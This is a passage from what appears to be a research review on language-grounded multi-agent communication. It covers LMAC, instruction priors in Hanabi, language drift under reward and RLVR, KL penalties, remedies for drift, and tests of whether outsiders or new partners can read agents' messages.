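LMAC beats the best learned-message method by 4.1, 6.0 and 3.4 points, or 2.1, 2.9 and 1.5 standard errors. This is fairly good evidence of an advantage, though Bae and colleagues chose the best threshold for LMAC and ran the other methods at their default settings. LMAC's lead over agents that receive the full state is less than two standard errors in every case and could be due to chance. Agents that sent everything did far worse than agents that sent nothing, so messages have to be selective to be useful, as LAMARL's agents also showed.

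In the foraging tests, agents on a grid see only the cells around them and can't collect any food alone. LMAC learned faster than the other communication methods, finished with a higher success rate, and came close to QMIX agents given the full state. In football, two or three attackers try to score against a defender and a goalkeeper, and goals are the only source of reward. LMAC beat every other method in this test, including full-state QMIX. Bae and colleagues report the foraging and football results only as curves. They describe full-state QMIX as an upper bound, but it receives the raw state without LMAC's encoder, so LMAC's advantage over it may come more from the encoder than from the messages. Passing the full state through the encoder would give a fairer upper bound.

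Removing parts of LMAC had the following effect on its average win rate on the StarCraft communication maps.

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 82.9% |
| Without the imbalance step | 77.8% |
| Without either revision | 68.5% |
| Without the reliability loss | 76.6% |
| Without the cycle loss | 66.5% |

Both revisions helped, but removing the cycle loss hurt slightly more than skipping both. Together with the results from the swapped messages, this suggests that the encoder matters a great deal, but only when the messages contain useful information.

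The choice of language model made little difference. Win rates with four other models, including the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, ranged from 79.8% to 81.9%. The quality of the recorded games mattered even less. When the recordings came from agents that moved at random, LMAC still won 95.7% and 74.3% of games on the two maps in the first table.

Calling the language model adds little time or expense. One run makes five planned calls, three for programs and two for feedback, plus about two retries when the code fails. Together they use 70,400 tokens, take 1.75 minutes and cost $0.23. Training the decoders takes another 27 minutes. A complete training run on the three-Baneling map takes 7 hours 56 minutes, compared with 7 hours 45 minutes for MAIC and 4 hours 12 minutes for QMIX without messages.

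### What is readable, and what a stranger could use

LMAC's agents exchange numbers rather than sentences, but the code shows what each number means. A reader of the Python code can see that the first field is the seventh number in the Overseer's observation, and the game's description confirms that this is the Roach's relative horizontal position. The language model also has to include a plain-English explanation of its design. The code and explanation are a more dependable guide to what messages mean than LangGround's translations, which return the closest stored sentence even when none fits. However, the encoder turns the messages into 20 numbers that are as hard to read as any other network's internal values, so the code doesn't show what an agent concluded from them.

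Bae and colleagues did not test teams of agents from separate training runs. If two teams train with the same program, they should at least agree on what the messages mean. A newcomer would send correct messages from the first step, because the program computes them from its observations, but the newcomer would still have to fit in with its team's habits, as in LAMARL's mixed teams. The program is also written for a particular team, since the code for the Overseer map assumes agent 11 is the Overseer and all the others are Banelings.

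Two teams with separately written programs would have more trouble understanding each other's messages. One program might put the horizontal distance first and the other the vertical, and the messages might differ in length. Bae and colleagues had five language models write programs but don't report comparing the message fields.

Related experiments have produced different results on how often language models make compatible choices. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, used a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. Alice can signal with a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to let Bob see the animal. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Without an agreed signal, the best choice is to let Bob see the animal. But Gemini 3 Pro used the light to mean a cat, while GPT-5.2 took it to mean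 a dog, and each described its interpretation as usual or natural. Programs that models wrote independently also scored lower when paired with each other than when each was paired with itself. When Hayler and colleagues gave all the agents the same written principles for coordination, the agents consistently chose the safe option.

*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, by Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), reports much better results with newer models that could test and revise their code. The models wrote complete policies for Overcooked V2, a cooperative cooking game. When policies from separate runs of GPT-6 Astra played together in six kitchens, they averaged 137 to 211 points, while the best earlier training method in each kitchen averaged 6 to 112. Chirra and colleagues told the models to write policies that would work with unfamiliar partners. LMAC's prompt doesn't include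 this goal, and adding it would be an obvious first step.

### One sentence to settle a convention

Three years before LMAC, Hu and Sadigh (2023) had used a language model to steer agents towards a convention that a person chose. In *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, the person writes an instruction, and the language model turns it into a prior over actions, which is a probability for each action before any learning from reward. The agent then chooses the action a that maximises

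Q(τ, a) + λ · log p(a | instruction, observation),

where Q is the agent's estimate of future reward given its history τ, and p is the language model's probability.

They first tried this in a small game with five balls, some worth 1 point and the rest −1. Only Alice can see the values. She says a number from 1 to 5, and Bob either takes a ball or ends the game. Each ball he takes goes back on the table with a value of −1. As in the four-object game, many codes work perfectly, and ordinary Q-learning settled on arbitrary ones. Bob's instruction was "I should select the same number as my partner". With this prior, all ten training runs reached the natural code, in which Bob takes the ball Alice names. Only Bob had the prior, and Alice learned to name the right ball because Bob responded to that. The instruction didn't cover when to stop, so the pair learned from reward that a repeated number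 means there are no good balls left.

The main test was Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Two players build up five coloured suits in order, for a maximum of 25 points. Each can see the other's cards but not their own, and can use a limited number of hints to tell the other which cards have a certain colour or rank. Three wrong plays end the game with a score of 0. Experienced players often agree that a colour hint means "play this card" and a rank hint means "keep this card", but the reverse works just as well.

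Hu and Sadigh trained one agent with an instruction to treat colour hints as a signal to play, and another with the same instruction for rank hints. They asked GPT-3.5 whether the agent should make each possible response to each possible last move by its partner, and stored all 3,852 yes-or-no answers before training. The agents therefore did not query GPT-3.5 during the games, and the project cost about $200.

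A "yes" made an action about 2.7 times as probable under the prior as a "no". With λ = 0.15, this gave the action a 0.15-point advantage when the agent chose its move, and Hu and Sadigh halved λ four times during training, to less than 0.01. A bonus this small can decide between two equally good conventions, but it can't make the agent choose a clearly worse move. It also limits the effect of the language model's mistakes. With a simpler instruction, GPT-3.5 got about 3% of its answers wrong, but the resulting agents played almost identically.

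The agents adopted the kind of hint they were told to use, and scored nearly 24 points with partners from other training runs. Agents trained without an instruction also scored nearly 24, probably because all the agents started from the same pre-trained Hanabi policy, which had no conventions of its own. The prior let a person choose the convention, but it was not needed to make separately trained agents compatible.

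Ten people then played one game with each of three partners: an agent trained without an instruction, an instructed agent whose instruction they hadn't seen, and the other instructed agent after reading its instruction. The last column gives averages for completed games, which can be calculated from the other two columns.

| Partner | Average score ± standard error | Games lost | Average in games not lost |
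|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction in training | 9.8 ± 3.35 | 5 of 10 | 19.6 |
| Instruction hidden from the person | 7.8 ± 3.23 | 6 of 10 | 19.5 |
| Instruction shown to the person | 18.7 ± 2.18 | 1 of 10 | 20.8 |

Training with the instruction didn't raise scores for people who hadn't read it. Showing them the instruction raised the average score by 10.9 points, or about 2.8 standard errors, which is convincing for such a small study. Nearly all of the gain came from avoiding lost games. People who finished a game without losing scored about 20 with any of the three partners.

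Some of this benefit may come from telling people how their partner plays. Nobody received a description of the agent trained without an instruction, so the study can't separate this effect from that of the prior. However, that agent mixed colour and rank hints and would have been harder to describe briefly. The timing of the prior also matters. When Hu and Sadigh added it to an agent that was already trained, the agent played worse with itself and barely improved with instructed partners.

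In 2023, no language model could play Hanabi at a human level, so GPT-3.5 received only the partner's last move and gave rough guidance. By January 2026, *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) could compare 17 language models as Hanabi players. Chirra and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no answers with a complete policy, written by a coding agent that had read a set of conventions used by human players. They then trained agents by self-play with a penalty for departing from that policy. These agents scored higher than agents trained with earlier methods, both when paired with a bot that follows the same conventions and when paired with the test partners trained on records of human games from *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025). Both kinds of partner are substitutes for people, so the 2023 results from ten participants remain more direct evidence about human partners.

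### Language models that stay in the game

Unlike LMAC, *LangMARL* (Yao, Da and colleagues, 2026) uses language models as the players. Each agent's policy is a set of written instructions, and a model reads them along with the current situation before every move. After a batch of games, another model reads the full record and describes how each agent helped or harmed the team. Further models turn these comments into suggested edits, merge the edits and rewrite the instructions, while all the models' weights stay the same. After five rounds, agents based on GPT-4o-mini averaged 148.9 points in the hardest Overcooked kitchen, compared with 138.5 for the best of seven other prompting methods. Yao and colleagues did not compare their agents with ones trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. Running the agents also takes far more computation than running LMAC's. A game with 20 agents and 100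 steps takes 2,000 calls to a language model, while LMAC needs none once its program is finished. An advantage of LangMARL is that the whole policy is readable, not only the messages. A new partner could read it before the game, as Hu and Sadigh's participants read their instruction, but Yao and colleagues did not test this.

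## Why reward pulls messages away from human language, and what holds them

The agents' English deteriorated in the translation game, the picture game and Among Us, even though they all started from models trained on human language. Wording affects reward only through what the listener does with a message, so how their English changes depends largely on whether the listener can change too.

### Changing the code without changing the reward

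Let p(t) be how often target t comes up, π(m | t) the probability that the speaker sends message m for it, and ρ(t | m) the probability that the listener then picks t. The pair's expected success is

J = Σₜ p(t) Σₘ π(m | t) · ρ(t | m).

Suppose the speaker swaps the words "ball" and "cup", and the listener makes the same swap. The sum then contains the same products in a different order, so J stays the same. This holds for any relabeling of messages that both agents adopt. So once a pair has drifted from English, reward never pulls it back.

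That alone would only allow the messages to drift. Chance partly drives them away from English, because once a listener begins to accept "punk" for a child, the next "punk" is more likely to earn reward. The English is also imperfect at the start, and a garbled message earns more reward than a well-formed one if it distinguishes the targets better.

Lu and colleagues observed this drift in a toy game whose objects have five properties with five possible values each. They taught the speaker the right words for only 10 of the 3,125 objects, then trained it with a listener. For one property value, the speaker at first favoured the correct word but gradually came to favour a different one. By the end, the pair scored higher on reconstructing objects than on using the right words, so the listener was reconstructing some objects correctly from wrong words.

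If the listener is fixed, ρ can't adapt to the speaker, so swapping "ball" and "cup" lowers J unless the listener treats the two words alike. For each target t, the best speaker sends the message m that maximises ρ(t | m). If the listener understands English well, that message will often be a good English sentence. But the search covers every possible string, including strings that don't describe the target but still lead the listener to choose it. If "Jenny is holding a pie" gives the target a probability of 90% and "pie pie Jenny tree" gives it 99%, enough training will lead the speaker to send the second.

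### What a KL penalty aims for

A KL penalty makes unlikely strings expensive. For a fixed listener, one can work out exactly which messages the best speaker would then send. Take a single target, and let R(m) be the expected reward of message m and π₀(m) its probability under the reference model. The speaker maximises

Σ π(m) R(m) − β Σ π(m) log( π(m) / π₀(m) ),

where β is the weight of the penalty. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so the derivation in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) adds a multiplier μ for that condition and sets the derivative for each message to zero:

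R(m) − β [ log( π(m) / π₀(m) ) + 1 ] + μ = 0.

Solving for π(m) gives

π*(m) = π₀(m) · exp( R(m) / β ) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) adds that this maximum is unique and that no message the reference model could produce ever drops to zero probability.

The formula has the form of Bayes' rule, as *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out. The reference model is a language prior in the Bayesian sense, the exponential of the reward acts as the evidence, and π* is the updated belief.

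Suppose a clear English message has a reference probability of 0.01 and a reward of 0.8, because the listener sometimes gets it wrong. An odd string has a reference probability of 0.000001 and a reward of 1.0. The string's probability relative to the English message is

0.0001 × exp(0.2 / β).

The two messages are equally likely when 0.2 / β = ln 10,000 ≈ 9.21, which gives β ≈ 0.022. Below that value, the string is more likely. The table shows what happens if the speaker can send only these two messages.

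| β | Probability of the odd string | Average reward | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.07% | 0.800 | 0.001 |
| 0.05 | 0.5% | 0.801 | 0.02 |
| 0.03 | 7% | 0.815 | 0.41 |
| 0.02 | 69% | 0.938 | 5.7 |
| 0.01 | 99.998% | 1.000 | 9.2 |

When the penalty weight drops from 0.03 to 0.02, the speaker switches abruptly from nearly always using English to mostly using the string. The last two columns also show how much reward is lost to the penalty, because varying the weight traces out the highest reward possible at each level of divergence, as *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains. Here, keeping the English lowers the reward by 0.2.

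A real speaker has far more than two messages. If a thousand odd strings each had a reference probability of 0.000001 and a reward of 1.0, together they would overtake the English message at β ≈ 0.087, four times the earlier threshold. (Other good English sentences would count on the opposite side.)

If the English message also earned 1.0, it would stay 10,000 times as likely as the string at every value of β. So even a weak penalty can, in principle, favor English over a code that works equally well, but it can't keep agents using English where English works worse.

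A weak penalty also tends to reduce variety. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* attributes this to the objective itself, whose optimum often concentrates on few outputs. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives another reason for rewards of 0 or 1. When the network can't represent π* exactly, a small β favours the policy that succeeds most reliably, and a policy can easily achieve this by repeating one safe output.

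### Where the penalty falls short

The calculation treats R(m) as fixed, but R(m) changes when the listener is trained jointly with the speaker. An odd string earns little reward until the listener learns it, and the penalty makes the string so rare that the pair hardly gets to practise it. This protects against sudden jumps, but messages can still drift in small steps, each only slightly unusual under the reference model, with the listener learning each one before the next.

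Only the ratio of reward to the penalty weight β matters, so a β that keeps messages close to human language in one game can be too weak to do so in another. With the rewards and β used in Among Us, the factor exp(2 / 0.05) is about 2 × 10¹⁷, more than enough to outweigh the penalty on the crewmates' convention of silence.

The reference model's inputs also limit what the penalty can discourage. Unlike a text-only model, a captioner that is given the target can discourage fluent false statements, but neither model can prevent agents from using true captions as a private code, as in the picture game.

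Adding the penalty can even backfire. It combines two separate terms,

−KL(π ‖ π₀) = H(π) + Σ π(m) log π₀(m),

where H is the entropy, a measure of how random the speaker's choices are. Lee and colleagues' likelihood term in the translation game was the second part alone. Lu and colleagues tried both versions in that game, using a language model trained on photo captions. The full penalty, with a weight of 0.1, gave worse German and worse English than no penalty at all, and other weights were no better. With the entropy term removed, both languages came out better than with no penalty, though the English still drifted more than with seeded iterated learning. Lu and colleagues blame the reward for randomness. Their reference model had never seen the French sentence, which probably made matters worse, because a random choice among plausible captions is usually a wrong translation.

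### Three theorems about reasoning text

Sullivan and Koller, in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove general results about a related case, in which a reasoning model receives a prompt x, writes out its working z and then gives an answer y. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks only the answer. The paper's alternative to RLVR is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce example solutions.

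They define a model's language drift as

LD(π) = E[ KL( P(z, y | x) ‖ π(z, y | x) ) ],

where P is the distribution of what people would write and the average runs over prompts. The human distribution comes first here, whereas in the usual penalty the trained model comes first. The difference matters. This version is large when the model gives very little probability to things people do write. A speaker that always sent the same excellent English sentence would have infinite drift by this definition, although anyone could read it.

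The first theorem is that RLVR allows unlimited drift. The proof constructs a model that always writes the intermediate steps people would be least likely to write, then gives the best answer. Mixing more and more of this model into the original never lowers the reward, but drift grows without limit. The second theorem is that drift under supervised fine-tuning has a finite limit, as long as training never makes the model fit its examples worse than at the start. This limit depends on the examples and may be high, so a given supervised run can still drift more than a given RLVR run.

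The third theorem is that, for any limit on drift, some higher limit allows a higher expected reward. The model with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the most likely answer. People sometimes give other answers, so this model's drift is infinite, and any model with finite drift could still gain reward.

Sullivan and Koller's conclusion that nobody can limit drift without limiting performance is true under their definition of drift, which includes the final answer as well as the working. Suppose people who write a certain piece of working then give the right answer 90% of the time. A model that writes exactly the same working but gives a wrong answer only once in a thousand times has a drift of 0.37. Reducing wrong answers to one in a million raises drift to 1.06 and accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, and eliminating them makes drift infinite, although a reader would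 find nothing odd in the working of any of these models.

They anticipate this objection and reply that, on a problem most people get wrong, a model that writes typical human working and then the right answer must have changed what the working means. That is a fair point about such a model, but a model could instead write the kind of working that the few successful people write. The proof assumes that people produce every possible text with some probability. The theorem also does not quantify the loss in reward, and the paper includes no experiment on it. They cite better practical evidence from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, where a penalty for mixing languages made the reasoning easier to read but reduced performance.

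### Small models learning arithmetic

The experiments test a narrower claim, that RLVR causes drift when a task requires behaviour the model doesn't already have. Sullivan and Koller trained three small models on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, five times with each method. To measure readability, they cut off each piece of working at ten points and asked three small, instruction-trained outside models to guess the answer it was heading for, without showing them the question. In a second test, other runs of the same model, trained with the same method, made the guesses.

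The last two columns of the table compare how well readers did with the two methods. A negative number means the working from RLVR was harder to follow.

| Model | Accuracy before | After RLVR | After supervised training | Difference for outside readers | Difference for sister runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
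| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.56 |

The results for outside readers were much the same among checkpoints with similar accuracy (−0.28, −0.18 and +0.01), so muddled working from weaker models doesn't fully explain the gap.

Qwen could already solve many of the problems. In another 41% of cases, its first answer was right, but it then kept inventing and answering new questions, and the program scored the last answer. About two-thirds of its gain from RLVR came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma had to learn more, and their language drifted. In a problem about a dog's grooming, the RLVR-trained Llama called the grooming price "the total cost of the dog" and still got the right answer.

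This fits the hypothesis, but it rests on three models and one dataset, and Qwen differs from the other two in more than its familiarity with the task. The result for sister runs is harder to interpret. Sullivan and Koller take it as evidence that each RLVR run drifts in its own direction, as the counting argument would predict for separately trained codes. But the supervised runs all imitated the same human solutions, so we would expect them to be able to follow one another. For Llama and Gemma, the gap was also smaller with sister runs than with outside readers.

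In these experiments no other agent has to read the model's working, but the model itself uses it. When the researchers swapped in working from another problem, the model's original answer became much less likely. The model is in effect a speaker and a listener trained together in one network, so the first theorem carries over well to pairs that learn together. It doesn't carry over directly to a fixed listener, because the proof requires a model that can write anything and still answer correctly. A fixed listener would usually choose wrongly if it received the least human-like message possible.

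The practical counterpart of the second theorem is to mix human examples into the game, which should limit drift. Training on such examples minimises the divergence in one direction, as Lu and colleagues noted in 2020, and Sullivan and Koller later used the same direction to define drift.

### Human examples before and between rounds of play

Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interaction Between Supervision and Self-Play in Emergent Communication*, found that training agents on human examples before self-play works better than the reverse. Many researchers at the time hoped to let agents invent a language first and translate it into a human one afterwards.

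The game with a ball, a cup, a key and a shoe shows why. If human examples first teach the agents that A means the ball, only 6 of the 24 perfect codes remain, and the agents will settle on one of those through self-play. With two words taught, 2 codes remain, and with three, only 1. If self-play comes first, the agents may settle on a code in which A means the shoe. Teaching them afterwards that A means the ball then leaves A with two meanings, because the examples don't give the shoe a new word. Lowe and colleagues saw this pattern in a game with ten words, where later examples corrected the words they covered but left the code inconsistent.

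Even an ideal invented language didn't help much. One listener practiced on 50 made-up languages that had exactly the same structure as the target language but different words. To reach 95% accuracy, it still needed three times as many examples of the target language as a listener trained in the better order.

In a harder game, where the listener had to find a photograph among ten from an English caption, agents that trained on human data only at the start and then by self-play did much worse than agents that went back to the captions at intervals. Performance on human captions usually fell after each block of self-play, then rose above its earlier level after the next block of captions. Freezing the speaker during some of the training helped slightly. Combining 50 separately trained agents into one helped more, and letting all 50 vote on each choice helped more still.

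Lowe and colleagues tested only the listeners, on recorded captions, so this is evidence about understanding English, not about the messages the speakers sent. Lu and colleagues also measured the messages in the translation game. They trained with the game's loss plus a loss on human translations of talks, using three different weights. The last column of the table shows how often an image-retrieval model, given the English message, found the right photograph among 20.

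| Training | German BLEU | English BLEU | Photograph found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 15.68 | 29.39 | 21.9% |
| Speaker frozen | 22.02 | 29.39 | 21.9% |
| Game only | 27.11 | 14.50 | 9.7% |
| Game and human data, weight 0.1 | 27.43 | 19.16 | 13.6% |
| Game and human data, weight 1 | 27.35 | 29.73 | 23.7% |
| Game and human data, weight 5 | 24.64 | 30.84 | 23.5% |
| Seeded iterated learning | 28.29 | 29.40 | 21.7% |

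A weight of 1 kept the English intact without lowering the German score. But the table reports each run at its best German score, so it leaves out what happened later. In a follow-up, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) found that the English collapsed suddenly after about 150,000 steps. A larger weight delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, and it lowered the German score. When the English collapsed, the game and the human data began to push the speaker's parameters in opposite directions. One likely reason is that the talks and the photo captions use different vocabulary.

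### Learning from a copy that has played

Seeded iterated learning needs no human data after pre-training. In each round of the translation game, one copy of the model (the teacher) trains by playing for 4,000 steps. An earlier copy (the student) then imitates the teacher's English for only 200 steps, and the student's listener has 300 steps to adjust. The next round starts from the student.

The imitation is deliberately short because a student with little time learns regular patterns first and tends to miss the teacher's newest quirks. Consistent with this, a separate language model rated the student's English as more natural than the teacher's in most rounds. In the toy game, drift returned when students imitated the teacher's full probabilities for too long, which also fits this explanation. The procedure protects against drift only while it continues. When Lu and colleagues switched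 to ordinary training after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps, the English began to deteriorate at once.

In 63% of comparisons, raters who could see the French preferred sentences from seeded iterated learning to sentences from agents that mixed human data into their training, but the difference was not statistically significant. They preferred human translations to both. The student in seeded iterated learning also assigned lower probability to human translations than those agents did. The follow-up therefore combined the two methods by adding human data to the teacher's training. This gave the best English of all, with no late collapse during the experiment. However, all of these agents were small recurrent networks.

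### A growing population of partners

In *Dynamic population-based meta-learning for multi-agent communication with natural language*, Gupta, Lanctot and Lazaridou (2021) tried to prevent private agreements by giving each agent many partners. They kept up to 200 earlier versions of the speaker and listener as partners and added new ones throughout training, because a group that trains together for long enough can end up sharing the same quirks.

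In each round, a "meta-listener" first trains with all the stored speakers. Its training rewards good performance after one step of adjustment to a particular speaker, so it learns to adapt quickly. The newest speaker then plays with this listener, trains on human captions again and joins the store. A "meta-speaker" learns the same way from stored listeners.

In one game the agents described photographs in English, and in the other they described English sentences in German. Both games had 5,000 human examples. The table compares the agents' messages with human ones.

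| Method | English captions, BLEU | German sentences, BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Human examples only | 24.2 | 20.8 |
| Human examples and self-play | 26.1 | 21.7 |
| Seeded iterated learning | 25.6 | 21.6 |
| Meta-learning with a fixed population | 25.4 | 21.1 |
| Population with periodic resets to pre-trained agents | 28.4 | 23.9 |
| Growing population | 29.3 | 25.2 |

The growing population also succeeded most often in the game and in tests with 45 students, who played as both listeners and speakers. Unlike agents from the fixed population, five separately trained speakers and listeners worked nearly as well with each other as with their own partners.

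Part of the advantage in German may have a simpler explanation. The speaker trained only on human examples scored 24.6 when it sampled its words, up from 20.8 when it always took the most probable one. The researchers also removed captions by the student speakers that other students interpreted inconsistently, which made the human messages easier to understand than usual.

More partners make it harder to keep a code that only one listener understands, but the captions are what make the shared code English. When Gupta and colleagues cut the captions to 2,000, agents trained from scratch had a BLEU score of about 0 but scored higher in the picture game than any method that used English.

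### What each remedy costs

The table brings together these remedies and those from earlier experiments. The costs come from different games and are only roughly comparable.

| Remedy | What stays fixed | Drift it limits | Cost in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen speaker | The speaker's weights | Structural and semantic | 5 BLEU points in German |
| Fixed listener | The listener's weights | Pragmatic, apart from the listener's own errors | 14 points of success for one speaker in the picture game, none for three others |
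| KL penalty | A reference model | Structural, and semantic if the model sees the target | 3 points of success in the picture game |
| Human data during the game | A set of human examples | Structural and semantic, until a late collapse | None at weight 1, 2.5 BLEU points at weight 5 |
| Seeded iterated learning | Nothing permanently | Structural and semantic | None with small networks, but it failed with transformers |
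| Periodic return towards the pre-trained weights | The pre-trained weights | Structural and semantic | 0.3 BLEU points in German |
| Growing population with captions | Human captions and earlier partners | All three, with pragmatic drift limited by the partners | None with 5,000 captions |

Remedies that act only on the speaker's text do little to prevent pragmatic drift, so they also need a fixed or varied partner. The two kinds of remedy combine easily. When Gupta and colleagues replaced the separate caption phase with a KL penalty and kept the growing population, success in the game hardly changed.

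Several remedies don't reduce task performance, and in the translation game seeded iterated learning improved the German translations by more than a point over unrestricted training. This is consistent with Sullivan and Koller's third theorem, which concerns the best reward that any model could reach within a given limit on drift. Training usually ends well below that reward, and staying near English can make a good solution easier to find.

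## Can outsiders read the messages, and can new partners use them?

Most remedies for drift keep messages close to human language. This is useful only if it lets people read the messages or lets agents work with partners they have never met, and writing the messages in English may not be enough for either. *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026), a proposal for using language models in manufacturing, claims that natural language has the practical benefit of letting a human supervisor read the messages without decoding them.

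### Three claims about a message

A message can look like English, be understood correctly by an outsider, or change what a partner does. Researchers often test one of these properties and report another, but the earlier cases show that a message can easily have one without the others.

In the picture game, trained listeners acted correctly on true English captions, but people given the same captions had to guess. LangGround's lookup produces fluent English even from meaningless vectors. The silent crewmates in Among Us decided votes without words. The programs that GPT-4.1 wrote for Bae and colleagues send bare numbers rather than English, but anyone who reads the code can find out what each number means.

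BLEU, cosine similarity and the probability a language model gives a message mostly measure how much the message looks like English. A test of understanding needs someone to use the message, for instance to pick out a picture. A different kind of test is needed to find out whether the message changes a partner's behaviour.

### Does anybody act on the messages?

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguish positive signalling from positive listening. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. It shows positive listening if some message makes it behave differently than a blank one would. They found that most measures in use at the time captured only signalling.

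One such measure is speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message m and its own next action a:

SC = Σ p(a, m) · log [ p(a, m) / ( p(a) · p(m) ) ].

It is 0 if the message reveals nothing about the action, and it rises as the message becomes a better predictor.

Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on a game in which both see a table of payoffs that changes every round, each sends a symbol, and then both act at the same time. Speaker consistency measures how closely an agent's symbols match its own moves. With two actions and four symbols, it reached 0.20, compared with 0.001 for random symbols, so the agents seemed to be announcing their moves. The researchers then repeated the training but replaced every symbol with a random one before the partner saw it. The agents' original symbols still matched their moves, with speaker consistency again at 0.20, even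 though those symbols could not help the partner. The average reward was 1.42 instead of 1.43.

This happened because the same network layers fed both the action and the symbol. These layers learn to sort situations by the best action, so the symbols follow the same sorting even if nothing trains them to. With separate networks for actions and symbols, speaker consistency fell to 0.03. LangGround's agents also compute their messages and actions from one hidden state, so their messages would probably be related to their actions even if no teammate listened.

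To test for listening, Lowe and colleagues hold the situation fixed, give the listener each possible message in turn, and calculate how much its choice of action depends on the message. They call this the causal influence of communication. If a listener goes left 90% of the time after one message and 10% after another, and both messages are equally common, the influence is 0.53 bits, out of a possible 1 bit for a choice between two actions. In the payoff game, changing the message had almost no effect in 89% of rounds with two actions and in 99.9% of rounds with eight.

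The researcher has to calculate influence separately for each situation. Suppose "come to the middle" makes an agent on the left edge go right and an agent on the right edge go left, while "keep to the edge" has the opposite effect. If the researcher pools all situations, a left move follows each message half the time, and the influence appears to be zero even though the listener obeys every message.

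Switching off the channel after training is a poor substitute for these tests, because a network can fail on unfamiliar input, such as a row of zeros, even if its usual messages contain nothing useful. Lowe and colleagues recommend training a second team without a channel and comparing the two. Swapping in a real message from a different situation also avoids unfamiliar input.

LAMARL passes a test of this kind, since the agents' moves changed when the researchers inserted messages by hand. In Among Us, the surveys before and after each message recorded changes in belief. But both tests used listeners from the original training, so they don't show whether new partners would respond to the messages. Researchers have to repeat the tests with new partners to find out.

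### The cases side by side

The table compares the main cases on both outcomes. The ± figure is a 95% margin of error.

| Case | Where the language model enters | From-scratch baseline | Who read the messages | New partners | Size and uncertainty of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation game (Lee and colleagues) | Reward for fluent English; both agents start as trained translators | None | Nobody; BLEU against human English | None | English BLEU of 12.4 without a language model or images, 26.2 with both; three runs each |
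| Picture game (Lazaridou and colleagues) | Frozen captioner | Speaker trained on reward alone | People | The same people, as listeners | People found the target 86% of the time instead of 50%, a gain of 36 ± 6 points |
| LangGround (Li and colleagues) | GPT-4's sentences as targets for message vectors | aeComm | Nobody; cosine similarity and BLEU | GPT-4, which also wrote the sentences | 1.8 and 2.0 steps faster in two tasks, 2.9 slower in the third; none above 1.5 standard errors |
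| LAMARL (Toquebiau and colleagues) | Nowhere; hand-written rules supply the language | Plain emergent communication and an autoencoder | Nobody | Agents from other training runs | Highest success rate in every kind of team; 25,000 games per kind, but at most seven runs |
| Among Us (Sarkar and colleagues) | Starting weights | None | Copies of the same model | New imposters, but no new teammates | About twice the win rate of training on game reward alone; three runs |
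| LMAC (Bae and colleagues) | Author of the message program | SMS and TarMAC | Nobody; a trained decoder | None | 37 and 52 points more wins than with SMS messages and the same encoder; five runs |
| Hanabi (Hu and Sadigh) | Prior over actions, from a written instruction | Agent trained without an instruction | People, who read the instruction | Ten people | 8.9 points more out of 25, with a standard error of 4.0 |

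Only the picture game both tested whether people could read the messages and included a speaker trained from scratch. The 36-point gain over that speaker is beyond doubt but not very informative, because nobody could have understood its meaningless symbols. The plain captioner is a better comparison. People succeeded 78% of the time with its captions, so learning from reward added 8 ± 5 points. The evidence is therefore very strong that human language helps outsiders, and real but modest that reward makes that language more useful to them.

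LAMARL has the clearest advantage with new partners in a multi-step task, and unlike LangGround, it uses no pre-trained model. None of these experiments combines a long task, messages that people have to read, new partners and a from-scratch baseline.

### Inventing a code first and interpreting it later

Agents could also develop whatever code suits the task, and people could work out its meaning afterwards. These agents don't need a penalty for unusual messages, and they can express things that no designer thought of. In Gupta and colleagues' picture game, agents that developed their own code outscored those that used English when human captions were scarce.

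Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, translated such codes without any examples of messages paired with their meanings. Their agents learned to pick out a photograph from ten candidates using messages of six symbols from a set of 64. The agents succeeded 71% to 80% of the time across four versions of the game, which used different rules for choosing the other nine photographs.

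The translator began as a language model pre-trained on English. It then learned from two separate collections, one of the agents' messages and one of English photo captions. Like the Nepali translator, it trained by back-translation.

The translations scored between 6.1 and 9.2 BLEU against human captions of the same photographs. Translations of messages from agents that had not learned the game scored 0.07. The same method scored 5.7 on Chinese captions, so the invented codes were no harder to translate than a human language, although the Chinese data covered far fewer photographs.

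The results are less favorable on CLIP's measure of how well a sentence fits a picture. Translations of untrained agents' messages scored 0.15, the best translations scored 0.19 and human captions scored 0.29. The best translations thus closed a little under a third of the gap between the untrained agents' score and that of human captions. They usually named the main object but missed details, and one added a mouse that was not in the picture.

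No person used these translations to find a photograph. A translator trained on captions tends to produce caption-like text whatever message it receives, as LangGround's lookup does. Shuffling the translations among the photographs would show how much of the score comes from sounding like a caption, and would be a stricter baseline than untrained agents.

Levy and colleagues suggest translating each message into English and back, then checking whether the original listener still understands it. This would test whether the information survives, but a translator that swaps "ball" and "cup" in both directions would pass, so a person would still have to read the English.

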